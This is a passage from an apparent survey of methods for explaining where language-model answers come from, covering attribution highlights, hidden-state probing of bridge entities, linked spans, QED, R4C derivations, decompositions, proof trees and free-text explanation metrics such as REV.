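A method can do well on deletion tests and still fail to reveal the source of an answer. Sun and colleagues calculated comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better, for two models on two datasets. They used log probabilities, so the scores are much larger than earlier ones and can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

| Method | World Capital, Qwen2.5-7B | World Capital, Pythia-6.9B | Fakepedia, Qwen2.5-7B | Fakepedia, Pythia-6.9B |
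| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token ablation | 122.7 | 113.6 | 843.7 | 815.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 118.0 | 114.5 | 834.6 | 811.1 |
| Attention weights | 127.9 | 96.4 | 849.1 | 614.1 |
| MechLight | 119.3 | 104.2 | 819.0 | 691.1 |

Attention has the best score for Qwen on both datasets and the worst for Pythia. Integrated gradients beats MechLight in three of the four comparisons, and in all four of the corresponding tests with two conflicting passages. MechLight never ranks higher than third in these eight comparisons. It does better on sufficiency, where it has the best score in four of eight comparisons.

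Someone choosing a method by its comprehensiveness score would therefore have rejected MechLight and, for Qwen, picked attention, one of the two worst methods for detecting the source. Deletion tests measure how an answer depends on words in the input, which is different from identifying whether the model used the passage or memory when it could have answered from either.

### Long passages and passage order

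With two passages, MechLight's scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the answer came from, and ablation's removed 17.9%. Integrated gradients and attention again left most of the uncertainty.

On the longer passages, every method also showed a position bias. Ablation and integrated gradients gave more importance to the later passage, nearer the question, even when the answer came from the earlier one. Attention and MechLight did the opposite. The biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so the content didn't cause them. At least part of the bias probably comes from the methods, because the two groups showed opposite biases on the same models. The models may also rely more on text in certain positions.

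Accuracy also fell as passages got longer. On ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with long passages, every method often failed to rank the copied word among the ten most important tokens.

Sun and colleagues then examined 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied its answer but the copied word wasn't in the top five. With short passages, about a third of the highlights were on punctuation, function words or stock openings such as "Fact:". With long passages, they were often on names and descriptions near the answer. In about half of the failures on two of the datasets, the highlight fell on the question itself (for example, "What is the capital of"), which doesn't show where the answer came from.

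### When an answer needs both sources

Every question in this study requires looking up a single fact, and each answer comes mainly from one source. The Harbour Clock question needs two sources, because the model gets Porto from the passage and the country Porto is in from memory. Sun and colleagues mention EchoQA, a dataset with questions of this kind, where the passage is sufficient only when combined with what the model knows. They did not test highlights on such questions, and they describe the lack of a known correct highlight for them as an open problem.

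The answer no longer shows where it came from. "Ankara" could only have come from the fabricated passage, but "Portugal" could come from Porto and geography, from the surname Reis, or from something the model had learned about the author.

If the passage were changed to give Reis's birthplace as Lima, an answer of "Peru" would show that the model had combined the passage with its memory, so a correct highlight would have to include "Lima". The highlight would still omit the recalled fact that Lima is in Peru. Sun suggests using free-text explanations for this part, stating whether and how the model's own knowledge contributed.

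### Reading the bridge entity from hidden states

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied incomplete sentences without an accompanying passage, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this sentence in two hops, a model has to recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then that his mother was called Lula. A highlight can mark "mother", "singer" and "Superstition", but it can't mark the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, because his name isn't in the input.

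It may appear inside the model. After each layer, a transformer has a vector for each position in the text, called a hidden state. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next word. Yang and colleagues applied the same conversion to earlier layers, at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", and checked how much probability went to the first token of "Stevie Wonder":

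> recall score at layer *l* = log softmax(*W* · norm(*x*ₗ)) for the token "Stevie"

Here *x*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, *W* is the output weight matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

The score means little without a comparison, so Yang and colleagues changed the prompt in two ways. They replaced the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model works out who the singer is, the recall score for Stevie Wonder should be higher with the original prompt. They ran the test on three sizes of LLaMA-2, a model family from 2023, with 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. By chance, the original prompt would have the higher score half the time. At the best layer for each model, it did so this often:

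| LLaMA-2 size (parameters) | Compared with a different song | Compared with a different relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 71% | 63% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% |

The comparison between relations is more informative because it leaves the song title in place. A model might recall the singer from the title alone, whatever the question is, so changing the song could lower the score even if the model never processed "the singer of". The two smaller models did worse when the relation changed than when the song changed, but the largest did almost as well.

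The score also uses only the first token of the name, so a hidden state that favoured "Stevie" because of Stevie Nicks would count just as much as one that favoured it because of the intended person.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found that for a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model's early layers identified the bridge entity, John Lennon, and its later layers then retrieved the answer, Yoko Ono. This suggests that a model could fail even if it stores both facts. Different layers store different knowledge, so the layers that remain after Lennon is identified may not contain the fact about his wife.

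Reading hidden states could therefore show which step failed, which a highlight can't do. If a model gets the Harbour Clock question wrong, finding "Porto" in the hidden states at the right point would suggest that the model made the connection but failed at the last step.

### Comparing hidden states with the model's explanation

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, used this idea to check explanations that models write about their own answers. The model answers a two-hop question and is then asked for a simple explanation. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, picks out the bridge entity named in the explanation. NeuroFaith then looks for that entity in the hidden states from which the model produced its answer.

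Bhan and colleagues read hidden states with a technique called Patchscopes. It gives the model a second prompt, "What is the following? Answer briefly", followed by placeholder tokens. In an early layer, it replaces the placeholders' vectors with the hidden state under study. The model then continues as usual and writes a short description of what that vector represents. For each question, the researchers decoded the hidden states from several layers at the last token of the entity named in the question. They counted an explanation as faithful if its bridge entity appeared in at least one description.

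In one example, a model answered correctly but named the linguist Morris Halle in its explanation. Its hidden states yielded Noam Chomsky, the bridge entity the question required. The explanation was therefore factually wrong and also didn't match the hidden states. Highlighting parts of the input could not have exposed this mismatch, because the model supplied both names itself.

The main test used Gemma-2 models of three sizes and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers. All figures are percentages:

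| Model | Accuracy on two-hop questions | Required entity decoded, right answers | Required entity decoded, wrong answers | Explanation matched hidden states, right answers | Explanation matched hidden states, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3 | 64.9 | 46.9 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
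| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 52.9 | 29.6 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

For the three Gemma models, the required entity was present in 44% to 47% of wrong answers. Many of these errors probably happened in the second step, as Biran and colleagues' account would predict.

When the models answered correctly, the required entity was missing from the decoded states in 35% to 52% of cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took another route, such as directly associating the entity in the question with the answer. This would be similar to the shortcuts in HotpotQA, but with facts from memory. Bhan and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-27B on Socrates, a harder dataset from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), and again found that explanations were more often faithful when the answer was right.

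The decoder may also have missed the entity. It read only one position and a limited range of layers, and a model could store the name elsewhere or in a form that Patchscopes can't decode. An explanation can therefore fail the test and still be faithful.

The opposite error is also possible. Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into an early layer, so most of the model's layers can still process it. If the hidden state represented only the song "Superstition", the model might still describe it as "a song by Stevie Wonder". NeuroFaith would count that as finding the bridge entity, even though the model would have recalled the singer during decoding and may not have done so while answering.

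The explanations named the correct entity more often than the decoder found it. For right answers from Gemma-2-27B, the rates were 77.8% for the explanations and 64.9% for the decoder. The explanations had the higher rate for every model, for both right and wrong answers. The decoder may have missed some entities, or the models may have answered by association and then worked out the proper chain of facts when asked for an explanation.

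Bhan and colleagues also changed the explanations. They used examples that passed or failed their test to calculate a direction in the model's hidden states associated with faithful explanations, then pushed the states in that direction while the model wrote. This made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations pass the same test, so any errors in the test also affect this figure. In the linguist example, the new explanation named Chomsky.

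### Was the entity used?

Finding Stevie Wonder in a hidden state doesn't show that the model used him to reach its answer. He is associated with "Superstition" whatever the question asks, and the model might recall him but answer by another route. In Gemma-2-2B, the required entity was present for 48.3% of right answers and 47.4% of wrong ones, so its presence was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. In the other models, it was present more often for right answers, by 14 to 23 points. We'd expect that if the entity helped, but it could also happen because easier questions make both the entity and the answer easier to recall.

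To find out whether an entity matters, one has to change it inside the model and watch the answer. Yang and colleagues did this by moving the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases the recall score:

> new *x*ₗ = *x*ₗ + *α* × (gradient of the recall score with respect to *x*ₗ)

The constant *α* sets the size of the push. If the model uses the bridge entity, then recalling Stevie Wonder more strongly should bring its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him, as in "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With *p*₂ for the model's probabilities after the two-hop prompt and *p*₁ for those after the prompt with the name, the closeness of the two answers is

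> consistency = −½ *H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½ *H*(*p*₁, *p*₂)

where *H* is now cross-entropy, which is larger when two sets of probabilities disagree. The comparison is with the model's own belief, not with the truth. A model that is wrong about the name of Stevie Wonder's mother can still pass, as long as it applies the same belief in both prompts.

A very small push increased consistency in 64% of prompts for the smallest LLaMA-2 model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest, again at the best layer for each. Chance is 50%, which Yang and colleagues confirmed with a randomly initialized model. So the entity affected the answer more often than chance, but the evidence is much weaker than for the first step and didn't get stronger with model size.

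They also counted how often a prompt passed both tests. When they compared different songs, up to 46% of prompts passed both with the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. Results varied widely by type of question, which the averages don't show. For prompts about the founder of the university a person attended, stronger recall of the university improved consistency more than 80% of the time in all three models. Up to 23% of question types showed strong evidence of both steps.

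These figures may understate how often models reason in two steps, because each push affected one layer at one position and the model could carry the same information elsewhere. But the test counts any rise in consistency, however small. It also measures the effect of making the model recall Stevie Wonder more strongly than it did by itself, which doesn't quite show that the model used what it had already recalled.

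Removing a concept gets closer to that question. Bhan and colleagues did this for text classification, where explanations name concepts such as "financial markets" as reasons for a label. They represented each concept as a vector *c*, the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without it. They then subtracted growing amounts of it from the model's hidden states *h* and measured how the probability of the label changed:

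> new *h* = *h* − *λc*, with *λ* from 0 to 1

For correct labels on news articles, the average share of named concepts that passed this test ranged from 55% for Gemma-2-2B to 96% for Gemma-2-9B. Bhan and colleagues did not use removal on the two-hop questions, so their figures for bridge entities measure only what was present in the model.

Swapping the entity is an even stricter test. If one replaces the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another singer and the answer changes to that singer's mother, the model must have used the entity to find the answer. Merely disrupting the hidden states could make the model fail, but it is unlikely to produce the name of the other singer's mother.

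All of these results on two-hop questions come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a newer way of reading hidden states, called the "Jacobian lens". According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), researchers use it to look for concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize", by measuring the average causal effect of the model's internal activity on its later output across many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers.

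This lens might detect a bridge entity that the model recalls but never writes down. Because it relies on causal effects, it addresses part of the objection about unused information. But it averages those effects over many contexts, so finding "Stevie Wonder" with the lens would show only that the model's state tends to lead to his name. Showing that the recalled name determined the answer would still require an intervention on the particular prompt.

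## Can linked spans, decompositions and proof trees state the missing steps?

An explanation can state a recalled fact directly, rather than leaving readers to search for it inside the model. Several formats allow this while keeping more structure than free text. The simplest links highlighted spans, and the most elaborate sets out a whole argument, including facts missing from the input. These formats can bring an explanation closer to a complete justification, but the model may never have used the facts that complete the argument.

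### Links between spans

Linked spans work best if we first turn the Harbour Clock question and its answer into a claim: "The author of The Harbour Clock was born in Portugal." Two links then connect the claim to the passage:

- "the author of The Harbour Clock" means the same as "Ana Reis"
- "born in Portugal" is more general than "born in Porto"

The label on the second link comes close to stating that Porto is in Portugal, a fact that neither span contains. This works only because the claim includes the word "Portugal", which appears in neither the question nor the passage.

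Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, collected links of this kind from human annotators for 7,071 examples from SNLI and FEVER. Annotators linked a span in one part of the input to a span in the other and labeled the pair as synonyms, antonyms, or a general and a specific term. Given "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", an annotator would link "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking", both as antonyms. The annotators knew the correct answer and had to justify it, so every contradiction needed at least one antonym.

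Three people annotated each example. They agreed closely on the type of link when all three had linked the same spans, but they often chose different spans. Of the 7,437 links between short spans in the SNLI examples, 4,046 were marked by just one of the three annotators, and only 831 were marked by all three.

All these links run between the two parts of the input. Ray Choudhury and colleagues discarded FEVER examples that needed links between evidence sentences. The Harbour Clock question is multi-hop because it requires connecting two mentions of Ana Reis. Both are in the passage, so these links can't connect them.

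### Finding the links a model uses

To extract links from a model, Ray Choudhury and colleagues start with its attention weights:

1. Pick the attention head in the last layer that contributes most to the model's classification.
2. Draw a graph of the input's words, with edges only between words in different parts. The attention weights are the weights of the edges.
3. Use the Louvain algorithm, a method for finding communities in networks, to divide the words into groups with strong connections inside each group.
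4. Join neighbouring words in a group into spans, and pair each span from one part with each span from the other.
5. Score each pair by adding up the attention weights between its words.

The result is a ranked list of pairs without labels, so the missing fact is again unstated. In an example from Sun, one important pair might be "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". A reader who doesn't already know that these are the same place can't tell whether the pair supports or contradicts the claim.

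The method had mixed results on six BERT and RoBERTa models. Models kept much more of their accuracy when given only the three highest-scoring pairs than when given only random phrases. But removing those pairs reduced the models' confidence less than removing random phrases did. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the pairs are often sufficient but not always comprehensive, and call the method's success "modest".

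Neither test shows whether the link itself mattered. Removing a pair removes its words, and the model might have used each span separately. The simplest way to measure a joint effect is to compare all four combinations of keeping and removing the two spans:

> joint effect = *p*(both) − *p*(first only) − *p*(second only) + *p*(neither)

These invented probabilities of "Portugal" are for the two models from earlier, one that follows the link through Ana Reis and one that picks the first place named. Every input includes the sentence about Jon Berg.

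| Other sentences kept | Link-following model | First-place model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Author sentence only | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Porto sentence only | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The joint effect is 0.45 for the link-following model and zero for the first-place model. A linked-span explanation based on this measure would therefore distinguish the two models, which a two-sentence highlight can't do.

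Common ways of scoring pairs don't measure this. Bivariate Shapley, for example, averages a word's effect, counting it as zero when a second word is absent, then does the same the other way round. Suppose a model always adds 0.4 to its score for one word and 0.2 for another, whatever else the text contains. Neither word changes the other's effect, but the formula in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) would still give the pair a score of 0.15. A high score can therefore mean only that both words are important.

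### Single words, word pairs and span pairs

Sun and colleagues compared highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. They produced each type with three scoring techniques (Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients), two models (BERT and BART) and two datasets (SNLI and FEVER), which gives twelve comparisons. A pair of spans contains more words than a single token, so they added tokens or token pairs until all three types covered the same number of words.

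Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness score in seven of the twelve comparisons, and token pairs had the best score in the other five. Span pairs always beat random choices but never came first. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words that make a span readable but contribute nothing to the prediction. When the number of words is fixed, each extra word replaces one that may have mattered to the prediction.

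Span pairs did best on sufficiency, winning seven comparisons to three for single tokens. This result warrants some caution because higher sufficiency scores are better under the paper's formula but worse according to its chart captions.

Agreement with people was generally higher for linked explanations than for single tokens. The table shows average precision, in percent, for attention-based explanations of BERT. "Words" means agreement on which words matter, and "links" means agreement on which of them belong together.

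| Explanation | SNLI, words | SNLI, links | FEVER, words | FEVER, links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single tokens | 77.6 | – | 56.9 | – |
| Token pairs | 79.6 | 37.0 | 67.3 | 10.3 |
| Span pairs | 78.3 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 28.1 |
| Random span pairs | 77.0 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 19.3 |

Span pairs are barely better than random pairs at finding the right words. They do better on the links, beating random pairs by 24 points on SNLI and 9 on FEVER. But agreement on links is still low, and links are all this format adds to a plain highlight.

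Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement. The explanations most like human ones leave out more of what the model relied on, so choosing the format that looks most sensible could mean choosing a less faithful one.

They also measured simulatability by training a second model to predict the first model's answers with the explanation marked in the text. Span pairs helped most in the majority of comparisons. Their largest gain was 7.9 F1 points, but single tokens gained 8.3 in that comparison.

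Sun and colleagues used BERT and BART, which were already old when this comparison came out, and did not test larger generative models. More recent work uses linked spans to help generate explanations. Sun describes CLUE (2026), which finds agreements and conflicts between a claim and several evidence passages and uses them to guide a free-text explanation of the model's uncertainty.

### Marking what refers to what

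*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) proposes a format that makes the links more exact. A QED explanation is a triple (*s*, *e*, *a*), where *s* is the selected sentence, *e* is a list of noun phrase pairs, and *a* is the answer phrase. Each pair contains one phrase from the question and one from the sentence that refer to the same thing. Replacing the matched phrases with a letter leaves a general pattern of inference.

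A QED answer has to be a phrase from the passage, so "Portugal" won't do. If the question asks for the author's city of birth, the explanation would be:

The explanation includes the sentence "Ana Reis was born in Porto" and links "the author of The Harbour Clock" to "Ana Reis" because both refer to the same person. It also includes the pattern that if X was born in ANSWER, then ANSWER is X's city of birth.

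QED can also state a link that a highlight leaves out by filling in phrases that the text only implies. One question asks who won season 11 of *America's Got Talent*, and the passage says that Grace VanderWaal "was announced as the winner". The annotation adds an unwritten "of" phrase after "the winner" that refers to that season.

The pattern is less informative. For a question about the number of seats in a stadium, the pattern is that "X's official capacity is ANSWER" answers "how many seats in X". A reader can check this rule, but it comes with no explanation of why it holds, and any world knowledge behind the inference is left implicit.

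QED also allows only one supporting sentence. Lamm and colleagues annotated Google's Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and found that 77% of the examples with a valid short answer had a QED explanation. Many of the others needed several sentences. The Harbour Clock is a borderline case, because we learn from the first sentence of the passage that Ana Reis is the author. Borderline cases were common, and the three annotators agreed on how to classify an example only about 74% of the time.

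Lamm and colleagues wanted QED to lead to models whose explanations reflect their actual reasoning, but the format doesn't guarantee this. In one of their two baseline tasks, a system receives the answer and then produces the explanation. It would produce the same explanation whether the answer came from a model that had worked out who the author was or from one that had picked the first city.

### Rewriting the evidence

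Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, let annotators use their own words. An R4C explanation, called a derivation, is a set of short facts, each made of two things and the relation between them:

> The Harbour Clock – was written by – Ana Reis
>
> Ana Reis – was born in – Porto
>
> Porto – is in – Portugal

The format allows the third fact, but R4C's annotation procedure did not encourage such facts, because workers clicked on a sentence in the supporting articles and then wrote what it contributed. Two experts checked 50 of the facts they wrote and judged that 48 followed from their source sentences. R4C derivations therefore mostly restate evidence and make implicit relations explicit, and they seldom add world knowledge.

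The restatement is still useful. In the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, one supporting sentence says that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second fact matters, so a derivation can leave out the first. The derivation can also state that Andrew Wood was a member of Mother Love Bone, which a reader of the highlight has to infer.

Inoue and colleagues collected three derivations for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions. Only 45 of the 256 workers who took a qualifying test passed. In 95.2% of cases, a majority of the other workers who saw a question and a derivation without the articles said they could answer the question.

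To score a system's derivation *D*, R4C matches its facts one to one with those in each human derivation and adds up the similarities. With *G* as the best-matching human derivation and *c* as that total,

> precision = *c* / (number of facts in *D*)
>
> recall = *c* / (number of facts in *G*)

Similarity depends on how many character changes it takes to turn one phrase into the other. If we divide that number by the length of the longer phrase and subtract the result from 1, "is in" has a similarity of 0.38 to "is located in" and 0.56 to "is not in", so the contradiction scores higher than the paraphrase. Using three human-written references instead of one reduces the problem of varied wording, and it raised the F1 of derivations by qualified workers from 69.0 to 75.6. A crude program that took the main verb and one neighbouring phrase from each supporting sentence reached 55.4.

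### Answering from a summary

A derivation written after the fact has no connection to how a model answered. *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) creates that connection with SuQA, a system that must answer from its own explanation. SuQA is a select-then-predict model that uses generated text instead of a highlight. One model reads the question and paragraphs and writes a short summary, and a second model answers using only the question and the summary. For the Harbour Clock, the summary might be "The Harbour Clock was written by Ana Reis. Ana Reis was born in Porto."

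The summarizer began as a model trained on news articles. It then learned to imitate derivations for 2,379 questions from R4C. Finally, it learned by trial and error on questions without derivations, where the training compared a randomly sampled summary *y′* with the model's usual summary *ŷ*:

> loss = −(1/*n*) × Σₜ [*r*(*y′*) − *r*(*ŷ*)] × log *p*(*y′*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sampled summary and *p*(*y′*ₜ) is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Training makes the sampled summary more likely if it earns a higher reward *r* than the usual one. The reward is a geometric mean of several scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. The scores cover brevity, rewording, grammar, relevance, whether the second model answers correctly, and whether the summary contains the correct answer.

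The table compares SuQA with a version that copies whole supporting sentences. Compression is the length of the input divided by the length of the explanation. For the third column, crowdworkers judged whether each of 200 explanations was enough on its own to answer the question.

| Explanation | Compression | Judged sufficient (%) | Answer F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied sentences | 4.2 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
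| Summary, without trial-and-error training | 11.2 | 71.5 | 65.6 |
| Summary, full training (SuQA) | 12.2 | 72.5 | 67.6 |

The summaries are about a third as long as the copied sentences. The difference in sufficiency is only five explanations out of 200, too few to show that SuQA's summaries are better. The difference is much clearer for human-written explanations. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the R4C derivations sufficient, compared with 72% of the human highlights for the same questions. All the insufficient highlights contained the answer, but readers couldn't interpret them without the surrounding text, for instance because the highlight left out what a pronoun referred to. Rewriting can supply this kind of missing context.

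Rewriting also removes the guarantee that every word comes from the input. For a question about which of two games came out first, SuQA's summary dated both to 1996, although one came out in 1987. This was the only invented fact among 30 summaries that crowdworkers judged insufficient. Thirteen lacked the answer, and three lacked the fact connecting two entities.

Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that SuQA shows which facts the answer used but not how they combine. When asked whether Burton Cummings or Sharleen Spiteri was born first, it gave both birth dates but did not compare them.

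The summarizer could select an answer first and then write sentences to support it, like the dominant selector that Jacovi and Goldberg described. Its reward even depends partly on including the right answer. Inoue and colleagues kept the answering model fixed while the summarizer learned by trial and error. This made it harder for the two models to develop a private code, but the summarizer could still select the answer first.

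### Breaking the question into steps

A list of facts doesn't explain why those facts were the ones to look for. A decomposition does, by splitting the question into smaller questions:

1. Who wrote The Harbour Clock?
2. In which city was the person in answer 1 born?
3. In which country is the city in answer 2?

The references to earlier answers show how the steps connect, and the third question shows that the passage isn't enough. For "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a decomposition states the plan that the question's wording leaves implicit. It also states an operation, checking whether the dates overlap, which neither a highlight nor an R4C derivation does.

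Crowdworkers wrote such decompositions for StrategyQA, the dataset that contains the Aristotle question, and attached Wikipedia paragraphs to the steps that needed a fact. The evidence can therefore include text that was not in the original input, such as a page about Porto. A step that only compares two earlier answers needs no paragraph.

Researchers can score a system by how closely its sub-questions or paragraphs match the human ones, but a good plan may differ from the reference. For example, one could also settle the Aristotle question by asking when people first generated electricity. Even a system that matches the reference perfectly may not have used those steps to reach its answer. Tang and colleagues found that systems could answer a multi-hop question correctly but fail its sub-questions, so a correct decomposition is weak evidence of how a model reasoned when it answered the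 question directly.

The connection is much stronger if the system answers the sub-questions one at a time and passes on only the answers. The component that handles step 3 would then receive only "In which country is Porto?", so it couldn't use Ana Reis's surname. To check that step 3 depends on step 2, we could replace "Porto" with "Lima" and see whether the final answer becomes "Peru". The same doubts still apply within each step, since the component that answers step 2 might pick the first city in the passage.

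### Proof trees

A proof tree states what follows from each combination of facts. The facts are the leaves, each step produces an intermediate conclusion, and the root is the answer written as a sentence:

> Fact 1: The Harbour Clock was written by Ana Reis.
>
> Fact 2: Ana Reis was born in Porto.
>
> Fact 3: Porto is in Portugal.
>
> From facts 1 and 2: The author of The Harbour Clock was born in Porto.
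>
> From that and fact 3: The author of The Harbour Clock was born in Portugal.

The proof tree is the closest of these formats to a complete justification. It includes the world fact and shows where the argument uses it. It doesn't state that facts 1 and 2 concern the same Ana Reis, which QED would mark explicitly. A comparison such as "1947 is earlier than 1967" can be its own leaf. The tree doesn't explain how anyone knew to look for these facts, so a decomposition shows the plan better.

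EntailmentBank (2021) is a dataset of trees like this for elementary-school science questions. Its annotators built them largely from the facts in WorldTree, which Inoue and colleagues describe as a collection of expert explanations based on a fixed store of knowledge. Scoring compares the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions of a system's tree with those of the reference tree. A tree counts as fully correct only if all of them match, so a valid but different proof can lose marks.

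Proof trees are particularly good for locating errors. If a model answers "Spain" because it recalled the wrong country for Porto, the tree will contain a false leaf ("Porto is in Spain"), whereas a failure to connect the two sentences will show up as a bad step. This helps a developer only if the tree describes how the model reached its answer.

In EntailmentBank's task, the system receives a sentence that combines the question and its correct answer, and has to prove that sentence. The proof tree is therefore an argument for a given answer, regardless of how a model arrived at that answer.

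A system can instead build the tree from the leaves up, deriving each conclusion only from the statements directly beneath it and taking its answer from the root. Changing fact 3 to "Porto is in Spain" should change the answer to "Spain". If the answer stays "Portugal", the model isn't using that leaf, probably because it learned Porto's location in training. If the answer does change, the final step depends on the leaf, but the component that selected the leaves may still have arrived at "Portugal" before selecting them.

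## Do free-text explanations report the steps a model used?

For the Harbour Clock question, a single sentence can convey much of what a proof tree would: "Ana Reis wrote the book, and she was born in Porto, which is in Portugal." It connects the two sentences of the passage and adds the fact that the passage leaves out. But a model that guessed "Portugal" from the surname Reis could write the same sentence. We therefore have to test separately whether a free-text explanation adds the missing fact and whether the model used that fact to reach its answer.

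### Before, after or together

We can conclude different things from an explanation depending on whether the model writes it before or after the answer. In the strictest form of explaining first, one model writes the explanation and a second model answers from that text alone, so the answer depends on the explanation. But the first model may have selected the answer "Portugal" before writing anything, and if the second model also receives the question, it can answer without using the explanation. In a chain of thought, the explanation also comes first, but one model writes both the explanation and the answer.

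If a model answers before it explains, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. It can still accurately report how the model reached the answer, just as people can sometimes describe how they made a decision. But the model may instead write whatever best supports the answer it has already given.

In the third arrangement, one model learns to produce both the answer and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 model this way. It answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The answer still comes first, but the same internal computation is meant to produce both. The training doesn't guarantee this because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, a large model could learn to answer and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills.

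Joint training makes it easier to predict the right answer from the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the joint model's explanations to the T5 model described earlier, which answers from an explanation alone. On CoS-E v1.0, that T5 model was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% when the explanations came from a model trained only to explain. On e-SNLI, the difference was just over a percentage point.

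On CoS-E v1.0, adding human explanations to the question raised accuracy by 21.3 points, but adding machine-written ones lowered it, by 6.2 points for the joint model's explanations and 12.1 for the explanation-only model's. A likely reason is that models also write explanations for wrong answers. The model given these explanations had trained on human ones, which support the right answer, so it had learned to rely on them.

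### What the human explanations contain

Researchers use human explanations to train models and to judge their output. In the e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA datasets, people explained the answer labeled as correct. Their explanations justify that answer but don't record how anyone reached it.

The e-SNLI explanations were written to be self-contained, and they can supply an unstated fact. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman asleep at home and the other describes her gesturing to a camera. The explanation is that she can't be doing both at once. But Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) note in *REV* that most e-SNLI explanations follow a template such as "A implies B", which does little more than repeat the label.

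Chen and colleagues found many of CoS-E's explanations noisy or uninformative. ECQA also takes its questions from CommonsenseQA, but its explanations cover the wrong choices as well as the correct one. In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) reproduce an ECQA explanation for a question about a student contemplating a problem. The correct choice is "discovery", and the explanation rules out "reflection" because that would mean thinking about oneself rather than the problem.

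Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues rated ECQA's explanations as more coherent and comprehensive than CoS-E's, but ECQA's explanations can be circular. For a question about what is likely to happen after a day of housework, the explanation defines "get tired" and then states that this is likely to happen after a day of housework.

### Does the text add anything?

Simulatability is a natural way to measure what an explanation adds, but an explanation can score well just by giving away the answer. In 2020, Peter Hase and three co-authors proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. An explanation leaks if a model can guess the answer from the explanation alone. The method calculates the average gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then gives the two groups equal weight:

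> adjusted score = ½ × (gain with leaking explanations) + ½ × (gain with the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise an observer's accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The ordinary average is 29 points. The adjusted score is 20 because it weights the two groups equally, so the leaking explanations get 50% of the weight instead of 80%.

It also can't distinguish an explanation that supplies the missing fact from one that only gives away the answer. "The author was born in Portugal" and "Porto is in Portugal" both give away the answer to the Harbour Clock question, but only the second supplies the missing fact.

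Chen and colleagues designed REV to make this distinction. They first turn the question and answer into a baseline sentence with no new information, such as "The author of The Harbour Clock was born in Portugal." Two T5 models then estimate the probability of the answer. One, *g*′, receives only the baseline sentence *b*, while the other, *g*, also receives the explanation *r*. For the answer *y*,

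> REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

A positive score means that the explanation makes the answer more likely than the baseline does. Here are invented results for three explanations, if the baseline alone gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.60:

| Explanation | Probability of "Portugal" | REV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reis was born in Porto, which is in Portugal | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| The author was born in Portugal | 0.60 | 0 |
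| Reis was born in Oslo | 0.30 | −0.69 |

Chen and colleagues applied REV to explanations written by humans and by T5 models. One model was given the correct answer and only had to explain it. The others also had to produce an answer, either before or after the explanation.

| Dataset | Human | Model given the correct answer | Model that answered first | Model that explained first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
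| ECQA | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.242 | 0.405 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| e-SNLI | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

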